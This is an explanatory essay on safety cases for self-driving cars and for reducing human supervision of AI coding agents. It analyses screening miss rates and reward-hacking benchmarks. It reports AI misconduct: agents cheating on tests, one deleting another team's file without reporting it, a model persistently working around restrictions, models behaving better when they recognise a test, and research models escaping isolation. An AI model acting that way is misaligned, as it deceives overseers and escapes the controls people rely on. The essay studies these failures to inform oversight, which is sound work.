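Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers, which is more demanding than matching the average driver. The government planned to allow pilot passenger services from 2026 and have the whole system working in the second half of 2027. Companies have continuing duties after approval, and the authorities can investigate incidents and suspend a vehicle's authorisation.

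### How a safety case fits together

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The California DMV requires a company's description of its safety case to cover what happens when parts fail, whether the design is safe when everything works as intended, risks specific to AI, cybersecurity and daily operation. For driverless vehicles, the description must also cover what triggers a request for remote assistance, how quickly staff respond, and the average and maximum communication delays. The DMV separately requires companies to describe how they decide how many remote assistants should be available.

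Bloomfield and colleagues break such an argument into claims, evidence and the reasoning that connects them. "The car is safe" is too vague to test, so the authors of a case first make it more precise, for example "the car hits the vehicle in front less than once in a million hours on these roads". They then divide that into smaller claims until each one can be checked:

| Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
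|---|---|---|
| The car leaves enough room to stop | Proof of the following distance | A wrong braking figure |
| Its brakes are strong enough | Track tests | Tests only on new tyres |
| Vehicles in front rarely brake harder than assumed | Fleet records | A move to faster roads |
| The car detects the vehicle in front | Labelled recordings | Too few unusual vehicles |
| Software updates preserve all this | Repeated tests and proofs | An untested change |

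The proof in the first row is useful only because the tests and records support its assumptions. The case also needs a "side claim" that the rows together cover every important way the car could hit the vehicle in front. This side claim is often the weakest part of the argument and the easiest to leave out. Bloomfield and colleagues omit many side claims from their outline for brevity, but say that a real case would have to justify them.

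A "defeater" is a reason to doubt the case. It may be evidence that a claim is false, such as a crash caused by weak brakes, or a reason the evidence does not support the claim, such as tests on unusually good tyres. Authors should deliberately look for defeaters and either answer them or change the case.

Even a small doubt can matter more than the number the case arrives at. If the case claims a serious-injury rate of $r$, but has a probability $d$ of having missed a hazard that makes the true rate $R$, the expected rate is

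$$(1-d)r+dR.$$

Suppose a safety case claims one serious injury per 10 million miles, but has a 5% chance of having missed a hazard that would raise the rate to one per 500,000. The expected rate is then almost twice the claimed one. Halving the claimed rate with a better proof would lower the expected rate by only about a quarter, while removing the doubt would lower it by about half. Bloomfield and colleagues describe combining such doubts into a single level of confidence as a research topic, so a precise figure such as 5% would need a good explanation.

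### The risk of writing to persuade

A company that writes its own safety case has a strong interest in the conclusion. It chooses the claims and the evidence, and it knows which tests went badly. California's definition even requires the case to be "compelling", although it must also be valid.

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, even though the aircraft had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led an official review, found in 2009 that those responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, had treated the safety case largely as paperwork, and had left many hazards unresolved. An independent adviser had been involved, but that did not prevent these failures.

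An outside reviewer needs time, access to the evidence and a reason to look for faults. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest writing a counter-case, an argument that the main claim is false. A regulator could pay a separate team to write it and judge the team by the faults it finds. California's arrangements are weaker. The California DMV may consult outside experts but does not have to, and those experts must not disclose confidential business information. After companies objected, the department also accepted a description of how the evidence supports the case, because the full evidence could be highly technical and very long. A reviewer who sees only the description may not notice that the company left out a test, though the department can ask for more information.

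Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, it can be a crime for a company to withhold safety information or give false information, and senior managers can be liable too. This gives managers a personal reason to be honest, but it does little to prevent sincere overconfidence, which was a large part of the problem with the Nimrod.

Monitoring in service can expose a mistake that everyone missed in the written analysis. In the example with a 5% doubt, 50,000 miles without a serious injury would reduce the doubt only to 4.6%, while three million would reduce it to about 0.02%. But if the hazard is real, the cars would seriously injure about six people over those three million miles, so it matters how many cars are on the road when the first injuries occur. If it takes four weeks to recognise the problem and stop the cars, a fleet of 100 at Waymo's current mileage per car would cause about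 one serious injury in that time, and a fleet of 3,000 about 32.

Monitoring also has to follow changes to the system. California originally proposed that companies submit an updated safety case within ten business days of any important change. It dropped the proposal after companies complained that "important" was unclear and the work excessive. Companies now provide a description when they apply for a permit or when the department asks, so the version on file may describe software the cars no longer use.

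A regulator that finds a problem must be able to act without waiting for a complete explanation. California can now limit a company's fleet size and the locations, speeds and weather in which it operates. Local emergency officials can order cars out of an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave. Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, which Waymo failed to do during the San Francisco power cut.

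Human oversight takes longer to restore than an airliner's distance limit, which requires only a new flight plan, because a company that has dismissed trained staff cannot replace them overnight. If an operator with 3,000 cars cut its remote staff on duty from 70 to 35 and answers then became too slow, a regulator could order it to restore the staffing, but the delays would continue while new staff trained. Limiting the fleet to 1,500 cars would restore the old ratio of cars to staff the same day.

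## What evidence supports giving AI software agents less supervision?

Airlines could count engine shutdowns on one design for years before flying it further from land. AI laboratories replace their models within months, and the same agent may edit a file and then email a customer, so its record covers less of what it will do in future. But software agents build up records far faster than aircraft or cars. Anthropic has used such records, along with staged tests, to justify replacing human approval of each action with an automatic check.

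### What the usage records contain

Anthropic used two sets of records in its February 2026 study. The first was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made by agents that customers had built on its models. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering. The second set was about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code. Anthropic could follow these sessions from start to finish, but could examine the tool calls only one at a time.

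Most Claude Code turns were short, with a median of about 45 seconds. The 99.9th-percentile length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was steady and did not jump when Anthropic released a new model, so users' growing trust and ambition probably contributed, along with better software.

Claude Code stopped to ask questions more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of these stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval to act. Like Waymo's requests, these stops don't measure how often help was needed, because Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Interruptions are an imperfect measure too. Users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of them,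 but in another 14% they already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves.

Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is better evidence than fewer interventions alone, which could result from users paying less attention, because inattention would not explain the higher success rate. However, Claude itself judged which tasks were hard and which had succeeded, and an agent can succeed at a task while causing unnoticed damage elsewhere.

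Some form of human involvement accompanied 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Across the whole sample, 73% of calls appeared to involve a person, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Claude also made these classifications, and manual checks found that it sometimes labeled calls as involving a person when none was involved, so the true rates of human involvement are probably lower.

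A later Anthropic study covered about 400,000 sessions from 235,000 people up to April 2026, and put average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week. If all those people averaged that much, they would generate 4.7 million hours of exposure a week. By the rule of three, one week without a serious failure would put the failure rate below one in a million hours. A small robot fleet would need centuries to show the same. But somebody would have to recognise every failure, and nobody can read 4.7 million hours of work, so software agents have plenty of exposure but too few reliable labels.

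Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 user reports of agents misbehaving and rates 121 of them as severe. The reports are useful for finding kinds of failure to test for, but they are unverified, and they can't show how often agents misbehave without the number of tasks the agents carried out.

### From human approval to automatic screening

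Users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click through without reading. The approval rate alone can't show that, because if one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of all commands.

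More encouragingly, the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, so they evidently read some of what it shows them. But many had stopped reviewing commands altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the approval prompts switched off.

Auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a second AI model, which checks actions before they run and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible, or that go beyond what the user authorised. The agent then looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans on 14 August 2026.

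To compare the screen with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew was a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not really run. The published totals imply these results:

| | Person blocked it | Person approved it |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Screen blocked it** | 137 | 800 |
| **Screen allowed it** | 6 | 110 |

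People caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the screen caught 89%. If these people had also had to approve every command the screen allowed, they would have caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands it missed and would have had to answer a great many prompts. Their catch rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline directly measures the loss of attention that the studies of safety drivers could only suggest.

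However, the testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose by approving. A programmer whose company's database is at stake may well do better than 13.6%. In March, Anthropic said auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes. The experiment supports dropping approvals that people give out of habit, but it is much weaker evidence about an attentive expert who sees three important decisions a day.

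Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic's announcement does not give the share of sessions flagged in each mode, and a difference in those shares could reverse the comparison. For example, if the systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions, serious harm would be slightly more common in auto mode, at 0.072% of all sessions against 0.063%. Users also chose their own mode, and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

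### What a miss rate means over many actions

A screen can make two kinds of error: it can allow a harmful action or block a harmless one. If an agent attempts $n$ actions, a share $h$ of them are harmful, the screen misses a share $m$ of those, and it blocks a share $f$ of the harmless ones, then on average

$$\text{harmful actions allowed}=nhm,\qquad \text{harmless actions blocked}=n(1-h)f.$$

In March, Anthropic reported that the screen blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. At those rates, if 1,000 programmers each ran an agent that attempted 1,000 actions a day, and one action in 10,000 were harmful, the screen would block 83 harmful actions a day and allow 17. It would also block about 4,000 harmless actions, so a person who reviewed every block would see about 48 false alarms for each harmful action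 and might soon go back to approving out of habit. Letting the agent try another approach before asking a person avoids most of these reviews.

The result depends mostly on $h$, which neither of Anthropic's accounts of auto mode provides. If one action in a million were harmful, the same screen would allow one harmful action about every six days. The 17% miss rate comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 8% to 30%.

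Other tests gave quite different miss rates:

| What the screen had to catch | Cases | Missed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Real actions beyond the user's wishes (March) | 52 | 17% |
| Invented attempts to leak data (March) | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands from the tester study (August) | 1,053 | 11% |
| Apollo Research's attacks, before improvements | not published | 12% |
| Apollo Research's attacks, after improvements | not published | 7% |

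Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, kept some of its attacks secret from Anthropic. The improved screen caught about half of the secret attacks that the earlier version had missed, which suggests that Anthropic had not simply tuned the screen to the attacks it knew about. But Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an 81% miss rate in an independent test of 128 deliberately ambiguous cases. The miss rate depends on the cases tested, so a company needs a rate measured on the kind of work its own agents do.

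Multiplying $h$ by $m$ also assumes that an agent stops trying once it is blocked. If it tries three different ways of doing the same harmful thing, and the screen has an independent 17% chance of missing each, at least one attempt succeeds 43% of the time.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this kind of persistence in an internal model built to work alone for long periods. The model kept looking for ways around restrictions where earlier models had stopped. Some of its steps looked acceptable individually but together led to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this behaviour. The company paused access, added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions, and replayed a small set of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones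 they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

### How often agents cheat in tests

Researchers can also put agents in situations that tempt them to misbehave and count how often they do. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a test of reward hacking. An agent reward-hacks when it passes the check on its work without doing the work as intended, for example by tampering with the program that scores it. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each model cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another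 team was still using, and didn't report it.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude and Grok are from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest, a gap far too large to be due to chance. This difference is useful to a company deciding which model to run with little supervision.

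The 0.8% cheating rate is harder to interpret for the company's own work. A model could average 0.8% over 25 scenarios by cheating 20% of the time in one scenario and never in the other 24. A user whose tasks resemble that one scenario would face the 20% rate. But most real tasks may offer no tempting shortcut. If one task in 200 did, an agent that cheats in 0.8% of such cases would cheat once in 25,000 tasks.

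### Why test rates may not carry over to use

Small changes to a test can greatly change its result. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The share of runs with cheating fell from 33.0% under the ordinary instructions to 8.5% under the strictest, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure. Four models cheated more after a warning. Earlier audits of the same benchmark had found cheating in 0.3% of all logs and 3.4% of successful runs, while Kouremetis found it in 37.1% of successful runs. The models, tasks and detection methods all differed, so none of these three figures can be treated as a general cheating rate.

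Detection is a weak point in all such tests. People and AI models usually do the judging, and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that both can be unreliable. Efroni plants shortcuts in the tasks so that a program can tell when an agent takes one. This gives a dependable count of the planted shortcuts, but not of others that an agent invents. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses an AI reviewer checked against examples that people had identified by hand. It treats its counts as lower limits because the reviewer may miss some cheating, just as a fleet log may miss cases where a system needed help. The American standards agency NIST likewise cautions that its figures show what its tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model.

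Models also change too quickly for studies to keep up. Gray Swan's tracker lists three Gemini 4 models released between 10 and 18 November 2026, and the rates for the two in the table above differ by a factor of more than two. A company that had cut supervision based on Neon's 8.0% rate would need to test again before switching to Hydrogen. The risk may also change even if the rate stays the same. According to The Decoder, AISI warned that more capable models could find ways of cheating that are harder to detect and more harmful.

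The Poisson model assumes that failures are independent, but attackers make them depend on one another. In a public contest run by Gray Swan, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break models' safeguards, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. About a quarter of the participants succeeded at least once, averaging 133 successes each. Someone who finds a weakness can reuse it and share it, so a failure rate measured before the discovery no longer applies.

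Trajectory Labs tested whether instructions hidden in web pages and other content could hijack an agent, and Anthropic reports that none of 720 attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. If the attempts were independent, the upper limit on the success rate would be about 0.4%. But the test repeated each of 72 scenarios ten times, and if repeats always turned out alike, the limit would be about 4%. The attacks were also designed against an older model, and people attacking the current models would adapt their methods.

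A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. Suppose it recognises nine tests out of ten and never cheats in those. A measured cheating rate of 0.8% would then mean a rate of 8% when the model treats the work as real. Testers can make scenarios more realistic, and monitoring real sessions is a useful check, but an agent that expects to be monitored may behave better there too. Jones and colleagues' forecasts of rare behaviour would have the same error, because they extrapolate from the model's answers in tests.

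### Safety cases at AI laboratories

None of these figures alone can justify less supervision, so some researchers want AI laboratories to combine them in safety cases, as operators of aircraft and nuclear plants do. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed this for both companies' own decisions and regulation. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that such proposals justify the method by its use in safety-critical industries. That justification only partly applies to AI, because a safety case for an airliner can use measured failure rates for parts whose workings engineers understand, and a large AI model has no comparable parts.

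In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI calls for structured safety documents before any further reinforcement learning of its most advanced models. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and expects them to be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation, because new abilities bring new complexity.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, sets out what the company relies on in the meantime. A model must pass a safety review before each move to a wider stage of use, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a detailed Japanese account:

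| Stage | Who uses the model | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in an isolated environment | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | Staff, for real work | Alignment, automatic screening and monitoring |
| Public release | Customers | Alignment, automatic screening and later investigation |

OpenAI does not yet rely on alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) alone to prevent harm during research. It also isolates research models and has its strongest models attack the isolation to look for gaps. OpenAI added much of this protection after July 2026, when a research model escaped its isolation and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

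OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but the time before the order matters more. On 20 September, a model in training reached an outside chatbot through a configuration flaw. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. A faster switch would have saved almost none of that time. OpenAI now stops a job automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, so the response no longer waits for a human decision, which was the slowest step.

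Outsiders are starting to check such arguments. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on AI doing AI research. It published its review of the original text alongside an updated one, so readers can see what Anthropic was expected to change. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring on site.

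OpenAI's safeguards rely on tests, monitoring and isolation, none of which comes with a proved limit on how often a model will misbehave. The theorems about learners that ask for help do not provide one, because they require a measure of how unfamiliar each situation is, and nobody has such a measure for a language model. Isolation is the most promising candidate for a proof, because it concerns ordinary software and it failed in both the July and September incidents. A proof would have to cover the actual configuration, including the kind of flaw the model found in September. It would also apply mainly to the research stage, because a model that staff use for real work needs access to the internet, the company's messages and its source code, which isolation is meant to prevent.
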